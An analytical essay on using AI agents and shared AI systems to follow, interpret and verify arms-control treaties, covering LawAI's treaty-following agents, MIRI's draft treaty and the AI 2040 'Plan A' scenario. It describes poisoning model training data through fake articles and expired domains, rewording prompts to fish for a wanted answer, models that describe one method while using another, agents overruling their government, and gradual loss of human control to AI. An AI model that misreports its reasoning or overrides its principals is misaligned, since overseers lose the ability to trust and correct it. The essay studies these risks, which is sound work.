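### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

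LawAI's proposal deliberately gives AI a role in interpreting treaties. A treaty-following agent would carry out its government's instructions but refuse any action that would breach a designated treaty. The proposal covers agents that states use for work such as logistics, intelligence or military planning, and sets aside AI systems that negotiate or draft treaties. The main risk it addresses is the "henchman", an agent so loyal that it breaks a treaty whenever this would help its government, even without an order. A government with such agents could not convince others that it meant to keep its promises, because nobody could tell whether an agent had broken a treaty under orders or on its own initiative.

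*Treaty-Following AI* describes one way to build the refusal into a model that reasons in written steps. Suppose an air force tells an agent to move twenty missiles out of a repair shop, and a treaty caps deployed missiles at 500. Before acting, the agent would:

- notice that the move might raise the number of deployed missiles;
- find the relevant article and list the plausible readings of "deployed";
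- if the text leaves doubt, consult other rules of international law or the rulings of a tribunal attached to the treaty, and rank the readings;
- estimate how likely the move is to be a breach, and compare this with a level of legal risk that the parties have declared acceptable;
- refuse, or go ahead.

The acceptable risk deserves as much attention in the negotiations as the missile cap. If the agent estimates a 30 per cent chance that following an instruction would breach the treaty, it will refuse under a limit of 10 per cent and comply under a limit of 50 per cent. The lower limit therefore makes the treaty much stricter, even though the text is the same.

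An agent's interpretation of a treaty also depends on whom it represents. A neutral judge looks for the best reading of a text, while a ministry's lawyer looks for a defensible reading that suits the ministry. *Treaty-Following AI* doubts that governments would deploy agents with no regard for their interests, and accepts that the two sides' agents might therefore apply the treaty somewhat differently. It suggests that parties might tolerate small differences, but under a missile cap, they may not consider a disagreement over twenty missiles small.

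Agents could follow the ordinary rules of the Vienna Convention, but this would require a trustworthy record of what the parties have said and done. Rivals could try to corrupt the record by filling the internet with false accounts of state practice. According to *Treaty-Following AI*, a pro-Russian network called Pravda produced up to 10,000 articles a day, apparently to influence chatbots, and in later tests leading chatbots repeated its false claims at least 33 per cent of the time. A speaker at a panel described in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* cited research by Google scientists on how someone could plant a false fact in a model's training data for as little as $60 by buying expired web domains. Limiting treaty agents to an authenticated archive would block most such attacks but give whoever maintains the archive some control over the treaty's meaning.

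The other route is to write special rules of interpretation and create a tribunal with human members. The tribunal would settle disputes as they arose and could also rule on hypothetical cases in advance. Agents would apply its rulings. Authority would still come from humans, and this is the more convincing version of the proposal. A tribunal might rule in its first month that missiles under repair count if mechanics can return them to service within a week, and every agent on both sides would have the same answer. *Treaty-Following AI* concedes that such a tribunal might drift from what the states intended and lead them to withdraw.

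Dividing the work among several agents creates a further problem. Each may conclude that its own part is lawful and that only the combined result breaks the treaty. A laboratory could split a training run into ten parts and assign each to a separate agent, and all ten agents might honestly find no breach.

LawAI argues that a state is responsible for the errors of the AI agents it deploys. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, codified the rules on when a state is responsible for someone's conduct. A state is responsible for its organs, even when they exceed their instructions. It is also responsible for anyone acting under its instructions, direction or control, and for conduct it adopts as its own. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that a state's agents fit these rules well, since they run on computing the state pays for and can switch off. It rejects making the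 agents legal persons because that would distance a government from what its software does.

One obstacle is that the Commission's commentary requires "some action or omission by a human being or group" behind every act of a state. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that deploying and instructing an agent may meet this requirement, but acknowledges that other scholars think current law does not go that far. The parties could remove the doubt by accepting responsibility for their agents in the treaty itself. This would also close a loophole, since an agent could otherwise reason that it need not obey the treaty because it is not a party to it.

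Formally, the agents' readings of the treaty guide their own behaviour and bind nobody else, but an agent that refuses an order overrules its government for as long as the refusal lasts. Under this system in 1985, the Reagan administration would have had to persuade its own agents that space lasers were allowed. If the administration could override them, the Soviet Union would have gained little assurance from the system. If it could not, the administration would have lost the power to act on its own reading, and any record of the agents' refusals could have strengthened the Soviet case. An override that automatically notified the other side might be a tolerable compromise between assurance and control.

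### Language models as legal interpreters

Experiments on models as legal interpreters measure how they decide, which is only part of what states would want to know before trusting one. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. The model was given a simulated appeal by a defendant convicted of war crimes. The case was a real one from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the researchers had Anthropic's Claude write and then lightly edited. The experiment varied whether the materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court had followed precedent, producing four versions of the case.

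Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. *Treaty-Following AI* notes that law students had shown the same pattern in the experiment but professional judges had not. The model arguably did better than the judges by the standards judges profess, since how sympathetic a defendant is should not decide whether a conviction was lawful. But the 31 judges were split across four versions of the case, so only about eight read each version, and one case tells us little about judges in general. GPT-4o is also several generations behind the current models.

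It is hard to say which pattern is better for treaties. An interpreter that ignores appeals to sympathy would be useful against a government that pleads special circumstances every year, but less useful when circumstances really have changed, as they had in Syria. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner said in a lecture that AI is unlikely to replace human judges soon.

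Models do well as advocates. Researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, in which students argue an invented case before a mock international court. The entries received average to superior scores, some of them nearly perfect, according to *Treaty-Following AI*. The judges praised their organisation and clarity but found the legal analysis weaker. A government could use a model now to make the best case for a reading it had already chosen. That would give it better arguments in a dispute like the one of 1985 but wouldn't end the dispute.

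A model may also use a different method from the one it describes. Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked models about customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding. *Treaty-Following AI* recounts that the models described the correct method, which relies on evidence of what states do and believe, and gave plausible answers. When pressed, however, they revealed that they had searched the general literature, including reports by non-profit groups. A party that lost a treaty dispute on such reasoning would have a fair complaint even if the answer was right. *Large Language Models and International Law* calls for more empirical research on how these models could assist or reshape the field.

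Small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's answer, which allows manipulation. Suppose a model is asked in 100 different wordings whether missiles in a repair shop count as deployed, and it answers no to 60 and yes to 40. An official who wants a yes and tries ten wordings at random has a 99.4 per cent chance of getting at least one. The official could then present that answer as a machine's neutral opinion. Parties could reduce this risk by agreeing on a set of wordings before any dispute and publishing all the answers. A 60 to 40 split would then show that the text was ambiguous, which is more useful to know than a single confident answer.

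Randomness is another problem. The speaker on the Harvard panel concluded that language models "do not pass an ordinary reader test", because their design involves random and arbitrary choices. This seems too strong as a general verdict, since ordinary readers also disagree and their answers also depend on how the question is asked. But if every party uses the same model, its arbitrary choices affect how all of them read the treaty, which is a bigger problem than a dispute over one reader's opinion.

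### Leaving the verdict with governments

MIRI's draft treaty leaves final decisions to governments. The Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China, sets policy, approves inspections and appoints the director-general, and it can act only if both countries agree. The Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, reviews training runs and proposes changes to definitions, and either country may veto its decisions. A training run above 10²² operations needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector who are physically present.

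These inspectors can catch things that a fixed rule would miss. The draft bans any run that uses more than 10²³ operations to further train a finished model, so a laboratory might again try to split the work into smaller runs. Either inspector could notice the pattern and refuse the next run.

The draft also uses some vague language. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) quotes the draft's restriction on research that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance". The draft assigns the decision about what counts as significant to a research division of the technical body, staffed by representatives of the member states, and lets the director-general change the boundaries of restricted research in an emergency.

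A dispute starts when one party raises a concern with another and informs the Council. The accused party must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. Scher and colleagues based the five-day limit on the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten-day limit, shortening it because AI moves quickly. If doubts remain, the Council may approve an inspection, and the host must then give access within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, order the party to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which include cyberattacks and air strikes as a last resort.

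The procedure works best against countries that are not on the Council. A finding against the United States or China would appear to need the accused country's own vote, since the Council acts by consensus. If that country refused, the accuser would have to rely on its own intelligence and judgement. The draft allows any party to take protective action on "credible evidence". The Council would review the action afterwards, but the accuser could block the review. In disputes with each other, the United States and China would each act on their own reading of the treaty, roughly as in 1985. They would jointly decide what it means for all other parties, and could even amend it without those parties' votes.

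An alternative text spreads the power more widely. *Article III*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for a ban on superintelligence, has a council of fifteen states, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. If they can't agree on a change to the rules within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six states could decide the change.

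| Design | Who can change the limits | Who judges compliance | What can block a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Technical body, subject to veto; director-general alone for 30 days | United States and China together | Either country |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Secretariat with the council's approval; director-general alone for 30 days | Council of 15, which reports to a conference of all parties | Lack of a majority |
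| *Treaty-Following AI*, with a tribunal | The parties, by later agreement | Each agent before it acts, then the tribunal | Depends on the tribunal's rules |

Majority voting allows a judgement against a great power, which gives that power a reason to stay out. MIRI's later design, a two-member council with vetoes, is probably more realistic, though Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still say in the published version that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. Under either design, officials could still rely on AI for the analysis behind their votes. If inspectors had to approve fifty training runs a day, their signatures might mean only that the software had flagged no problem. The technical body should therefore publish how many approvals each inspector handles and how often inspectors disagree with the software.

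### Companies and host states

If the parties do lose authority over the treaty's meaning, it may pass to other people before it passes to an AI system. A model's developer decides what the model learns, and can later change its behaviour through further training, hidden instructions or filters on its answers. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that the interests of private companies shape existing models, and that a model supplied by a government might be trusted even less. A company could also change a treaty's meaning by accident. If it released a better version that interpreted "deployed" more broadly, twenty missiles would become unlawful without an amendment or a vote.

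The state where the company or its computers are located may have the legal power to order changes to the system, demand access to data or forbid the company to serve a rival. The other parties might never learn of a secret order. This risk would remain even if the company were honest and the model were excellent, because it depends on location.

Central checkpoints increase this power. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that, to reassure rivals, all treaty-following agents might connect regularly to a certified server that could audit their legal reasoning or supply the rules they must follow. The server's operator could reinterpret the treaty for every agent at once. Unequal access to information can have a similar effect. MIRI's draft requires the technical body to pass everything it receives or generates to the United States and China, but does not give other parties the same right. A smaller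 state might therefore have to dispute a finding without seeing the evidence.

Publishing the model's instructions would help, but the parties would still need to confirm that the published version is the one in use. A fingerprint of the weights could show this, provided each side can check it on machines it trusts. The parties could also keep a list of a thousand difficult cases and test every new version on them before it takes effect. If three answers changed, diplomats could discuss those three and accept or reject the new readings in writing. The old version would stay in use until they agreed, even if the company that made it no longer wanted to support it.

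## Dependence on the system and the power to withdraw

A party can keep refusing a new version of the system only if it could manage without the system altogether. Otherwise, the other parties can wait for it to give in. A party is dependent, in this sense, if giving up the system would cause losses it is unwilling or unable to bear. Dependence can develop even if the system never deceives the parties and all its verdicts are correct. The decoy treaty in *AI 2027* relied on deception, but a treaty that worked well for fifteen years could leave its parties with almost as little choice.

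### Losing control without deception

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control to AI through many small steps, without a sudden takeover. The same could happen under a treaty. Suppose two rivals let a shared AI system check a limit on computing. In its second year it uncovers a real violation, and it costs a tenth as much as inspectors did. Both governments let their own monitoring teams shrink, and universities that used to publish competing analyses lose their grants. As technology changes, the system recommends small adjustments to the limit, and the parties accept them because earlier ones worked well. After fifteen years, nobody can independently check the system's findings, and whole industries run on chips that it licenses. The parties still vote on every adjustment, but their consent is nominal because they can't judge the proposals or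 reject them without serious harm to those industries.

The early benefits are plausible, since the parties would drop a system that performed badly. These benefits also make the outcome less clearly a loss, because a government might knowingly give up some independence in return for fifteen years without an arms race, much as countries that adopted the euro gave up their own currencies.

Skills can disappear without anyone deciding to abandon them. If a ministry has 40 analysts, loses a tenth of them each year and hires no replacements, about 14 will be left after ten years, and those 14 will have spent the decade approving the system's output. But rivalry gives states a reason to keep their own capabilities. The United States and the Soviet Union kept their spy satellites throughout their arms control treaties, even after they gained the right to send inspectors. The United States and China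 would probably keep their own means of monitoring under a treaty verified by AI. States that never had large monitoring services, of which there are many, are more likely to lose their skills.

Officials may still have the skills to check the system but stop using them to disagree with it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. An official review noted that the crews had learned to trust the system's software. Twenty years earlier, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov doubted his computers when they reported five incoming American missiles. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles and partly because the warning system was new. He would have found the system harder to doubt if it had been right for fifteen years.

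Deferring to such a system can be sensible in each case but dangerous as a habit. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions correctly 999 times in 1,000, and an official working alone is right 900 times in 1,000. If their errors are independent, the system is right in about 99 per cent of the cases where they disagree. An official who always deferred would rarely be wrong, but would approve all the system's mistakes. Carro and colleagues' experiment with single advisers suggests that questioning the system might not reveal those mistakes.

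The system can change the terms only if the parties let it. If it may raise a threshold by up to 5 per cent each quarter, no single change will alarm anyone, but after five years the threshold can be 2.65 times as high (1.05²⁰). The parties could cap the total change at, say, 20 per cent until a conference approves more. They might be tempted to leave the cap out, because calling a conference for every new generation of chips would be slow.

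### The right to leave and the power to leave

Arms control treaties usually give parties a legal right to withdraw. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty required six months' notice, as does the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. When the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, it had little to rebuild because it had always run its own radars, satellites and laboratories.

Leaving an organisation that does part of a state's work is harder. For decades, inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear community, checked the accounts of civil nuclear material in Britain. After Britain gave notice in March 2017 that it would leave, it had to pass a law, train more inspectors, build an accounting system, and sign new agreements with the IAEA and with supplier countries such as the United States. The national system took over at the end of 2020, nearly four years after the notice. Britain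 had the advantages of wealth, an experienced nuclear regulator, and partners who wished it no harm.

Suppose a medium-sized state wants to leave an AI treaty with a six-month notice period. Its monitoring staff work at the treaty's shared centre, its records are stored there, and its AI chips run only while the shared system sends them permission. The state must replace all of this before its departure would be credible. The times below are assumptions for this example.

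| What it relied on | What it must rebuild | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at the shared centre | A national team that can read raw monitoring data | 2 years |
| The shared archive | A copy of past records, and its own sources of new ones | Weeks if it has a right to a copy, otherwise a year or more |
| The shared AI system | Software whose errors have different causes | 1 year, once the team exists |
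| Licensed chips | Chips that run without permission, from a supplier willing to sell to it | 3 years |
| The treaty's complaints procedure | Intelligence agreements with allies, and a way to raise concerns with former partners | 1 year |

The state would need three years to assemble a team and then build the software, and getting new chips would take the same three years. Its withdrawal would take effect six months after it gave notice. For the next two and a half years it would be outside the treaty, unable to see what its rivals were doing, and perhaps without working AI chips. The other parties can work this out too, so a threat to leave would not worry them much.

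A state that would find it expensive to leave may also have to accept worse terms for staying. Suppose leaving would cost the state $30 billion. Over ten years, ignoring interest, it would do better to accept any change that cost it less than $3 billion a year, and its partners could exploit this. If the state spent $300 million a year on a small team, an archive and reserve chips, and this cut the cost of leaving to $5 billion, its partners could impose at most $500 million a year in added costs.

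A longer notice period might help, since the state could rebuild while its rivals still had to comply. But if it was leaving because it no longer trusted the system, it would have to keep obeying it for three more years. A standing right to build up its own capacity, without giving notice or reasons, would serve it better. The United States and China would need such a right less than most states, because each has its own chip designers, satellites and intelligence agencies. They could therefore use the six-month withdrawal clause much more easily than most other parties, even though it gives every party the same right to leave.

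### Keeping the exit usable

Drafters can guard against much of this. Under the test-ban treaty, states receive the raw recordings and can analyse them without the data centre's software. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design on MIRI's website, similarly separates collecting evidence from analysing it in AI data centres. Network taps capture evidence of what the machines are doing, and the operator commits to the records in advance. Isolated computers then evaluate a random sample. The parts on which security depends are small, so that each side can secure them without relying on the other. If a party lost confidence in the evaluating software, it could in principle replace the software and keep the taps.

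Staff also need practice judging compliance without the system. A treaty could set aside one month a year, chosen by lot, in which each party's own staff judge compliance before they see the system's findings. The parties would then compare the results. It would be a warning sign if national teams never disagreed with the system, since independent analysts should at least occasionally make different mistakes.

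Chips are the hardest thing to keep in reserve, because a stock of chips that run without permission is what inspectors are looking for. The parties would have to declare the reserve, seal it, let inspectors count it, and agree in advance when a party may break the seals. A finance ministry might still cut funding for reserves and exercises, because they would seem wasteful while the shared system worked.

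### Plan A

*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, contains the most detailed plan for an AI agreement that states could reverse. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China make a deal called Plan A, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. On the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Daniel Kokotajlo described four principles: buy time, make AI research transparent, spread AI widely, and keep the progress reversible (Rodriguez and Cox 2026). The AI Futures Project puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo thinks that even then the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15 per cent.

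The plan starts with tracking chips, as Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make. They find existing chips through customer records and by looking for large data centres, which use too much electricity to hide easily. They then move nearly all of these chips to licensed data centres that the other side can audit. Each country still regulates its own companies. Kokotajlo expects the initial monitoring hardware to cost less than $10 billion and to add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

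Plan A estimates that this would account for 98.5 per cent of existing chips. If China hid the rest and used them to train a dangerous military AI, Plan A calculates that it would take more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. The ten-year estimate depends on how efficient AI training becomes. A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement objects that researchers could publish an algorithm good enough to make superhuman AI on modest hardware. Plan A tries to slow the development of algorithms, but the commenter wants penalties for spreading them. Alexander accepts that a deal between distrustful states becomes impossible once someone can train a dangerous AI on an ordinary university's computers, which is one reason the plan doesn't simply call for a fifty-year pause.

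Companies must also open up their research, because counting chips would not show which uses are dangerous. They would disclose "everything but the model weights", as Kokotajlo puts it in Axios' *First look*. Planned Obsolescence, a blog post by someone who works at the AI evaluation group METR, argues that this would make rules much easier to enforce. For a recent report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR had to justify each question to the companies in advance, then wait months while they decided what it could publish. If outsiders could see all the research, competing scientists could object to a practice that broke the spirit of a vague rule, so drafters wouldn't have to foresee every loophole. The post acknowledges that companies would lose valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead.

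This openness could reduce dependence, because no single body would control the evidence. But Plan A also gives AI systems a lot of work. AIs from different companies and countries watch one another inside the data centres and report anything suspicious to people. In the 2030s, AIs as capable as top human experts take over most alignment research, and AI forecasters advise voters and politicians. By 2036 only 8 per cent of Americans have paid jobs. The people who are supposed to judge the AI systems would therefore get much of their information from other AI systems, though from several competing ones.

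### How Plan A could be reversed

If a deal like this failed, both sides would have far more computing power than when they signed it. Forethought, a research group broadly sympathetic to the plan, analyzes the danger this creates in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. It estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power would make an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. In the scenario, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, so an explosion would be about 25 (5²) times faster in 2033 and 625 (5⁴) times faster in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and about fourteen hours in 2040.

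The plan relies on "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China puts its own in Canada. The chips in each country's centres also need regular encrypted messages from the rival government to keep working. If one side breaks the deal, the other stops the messages and destroys the centres, and it must expect the same in return. Each country keeps a reserve, about as large as its computing power before the deal, that is not exposed to this threat. Unlike chips that run only Consensus-1, these chips let governments end the arrangement.

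A government would probably never use this power. Forethought points out that a government that discovered cheating would have to choose between certain economic ruin and an uncertain danger. To stop the cheat from rebuilding quickly, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, and so most of the physical economy. The reserves would also favour the United States. In the scenario, China has 20 per cent of the world's computing power in 2040 and the United States has 35 per cent, but China's reserve is only a tenth the size of the United States' reserve.

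Ordinary voters would have as much to lose. In the scenario, Americans receive a "citizen's dividend" tied to the supply of computing power. It starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million two years later, after adjusting for falling prices. Few people still have paid work, so a president who set off the mutual destruction would cut off most families' main income. Withdrawal remains technically possible but is politically close to unthinkable, so the dependence argument applies even to a plan designed to be reversible.

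Forethought suggests that, as computing power grows, governments could restore the threat by programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. That would make cheating less attractive, but it would take away the decision that the governments were supposed to keep. It would also leave little room for error. If such a system had a one in 100,000 chance of a false alarm each day, the chance of at least one over ten years would be about 3.6 per cent.

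A slower build-up of computing power would avoid much of this. Forethought leans towards a variant that bans new chip factories at first and lets AI improve gradually through better software. If that went badly, the parties could still add computing power later, but they would find it very hard to destroy data centres they had come to need. But the AI systems might become harder to understand under this variant, and better software could leak to secret projects more easily than chips.

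### Disputes that the plan leaves open

A state also needs a way to contest a decision without leaving. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A offers little between persuasion and destruction. It quotes an episode in which a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators consider the research safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until China agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. Over time, countries ban whatever most of them consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout". The critic doubts that a government would expose its economy to a rival without knowing how the two would settle such disputes.

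Kokotajlo replies that his team debated how much structure to include, and that transparency with improvised bargaining would still be better than the current race. In the interview, he compares Plan A to the US-Soviet alliance in the Second World War, when officials coordinated constantly without trusting each other. That alliance had a common enemy and a clear end, while an agreement lasting a decade or more would have neither. Constant contact would still help both governments keep people who understand the agreement.

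The same critic compares the plan with nuclear deterrence. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but a dangerous advance in AI might be visible only to experts who disagree. Algorism, in an essay drafted with the help of AI systems, also points out that someone must decide whether a discrepancy in the computing records is an accounting error or a secret project. The essay notes that in the scenario's own account of how the plan could fail, the monitoring often works but regulators defer to companies or leaders explain the warnings away. It proposes a code of conduct for decision-makers, which seems too weak to restrain a leader with a strong interest in one answer.

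Agreeing in advance on what counts as an alarm might work better. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi quotes Vitalik Buterin's suggestion that supporters and opponents of a slowdown agree on triggers, such as unemployment above 25 per cent, that would make them more open to one. Zvi likes the idea but asks who would honour the agreement, since developers have passed earlier red lines with little hesitation. Parties to a treaty could at least make some triggers binding, for example by requiring a human review whenever national teams and the shared system disagree on more than a set number of cases.

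The broadest criticism comes from Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, which argues that monitoring can show whether a state has kept an obligation but can't give it a reason to stay once its leaders or relative power have changed. Friedman reports that the scenario's own analysis gives the agreement roughly a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. He also considers the vulnerable data centres dangerous, because a government that expected to lose them might attack first. He would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections, reversible concessions and withdrawal periods, and treat Plan A as a distant possibility. This would do less to stop a race that Kokotajlo expects to peak within a few years, but it would let governments find out how hard it is to leave before they had much to lose.

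The plan's reversibility is temporary. Once people are very certain that the AI systems are aligned, perhaps around 2040, they give those systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while elected leaders keep control of everyday policy. Alexander expects the AIs to settle remaining conflicts between countries through "incomprehensible economic bargaining among themselves". Governments would then depend on agreements they could not follow, as in the earlier scenarios, but this time by choice. If alignment remains unsolved, Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely. But most of the evidence that alignment has been solved would come from work by AI systems. Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Zvi quotes, expects people who work with AIs on alignment to converge on wrong answers and continue when they should stop.

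### What governments depend on now

States already rely on systems they can't check, mostly the intelligence services of a few large countries. In February 2003, the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented evidence of Iraqi weapons programmes to the UN Security Council. Most other governments had no satellites or intercepted messages to compare with it, and his main claims turned out to be false. The wider case for war also included documents that supposedly showed Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The IAEA was able to examine these and found that they were forgeries.

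AI could let more states check compliance for themselves. A ministry with three analysts can't search a whole country's satellite images every week, but it might manage with a program that picks out new construction. It could then question a powerful ally's accusation instead of having to accept or ignore it. This would reduce the ministry's dependence only if it ran the program itself, on images it could buy from several suppliers. If it received only a central system's conclusions, it would rely on that system's operator instead of foreign intelligence agencies. Even that could be an improvement if several rival states supervised the operator.

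Refusing AI help might also mean having no agreement at all. The more AI activity the parties want to keep, the more they will probably need AI to monitor it. Suppose a treaty lets a million AI researchers keep working in licensed data centres, and each writes 10,000 words a day. Reading everything would take 200,000 human inspectors, each reading 50,000 words a day. Inspectors could read a sample instead, but they might miss a rare and dangerous exchange. AI monitors could read it all. A treaty that shut down most of the chips would leave much less to monitor, and people could check compliance with simple equipment, but governments would give up far more of the economic benefits.

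Harack and colleagues expect an agreement on AI in weapons and other mobile devices to be harder to reach than one on data centres, and they recommend early research to reduce the costs and security risks of verification. Governments have barely begun this work. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* reports that, after a summit in September 2026, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and open a channel for AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November. The IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to develop joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. Negotiators could include national monitoring teams and rights to raw data in that preparation, while both countries still have the people and equipment to do without a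 shared system.
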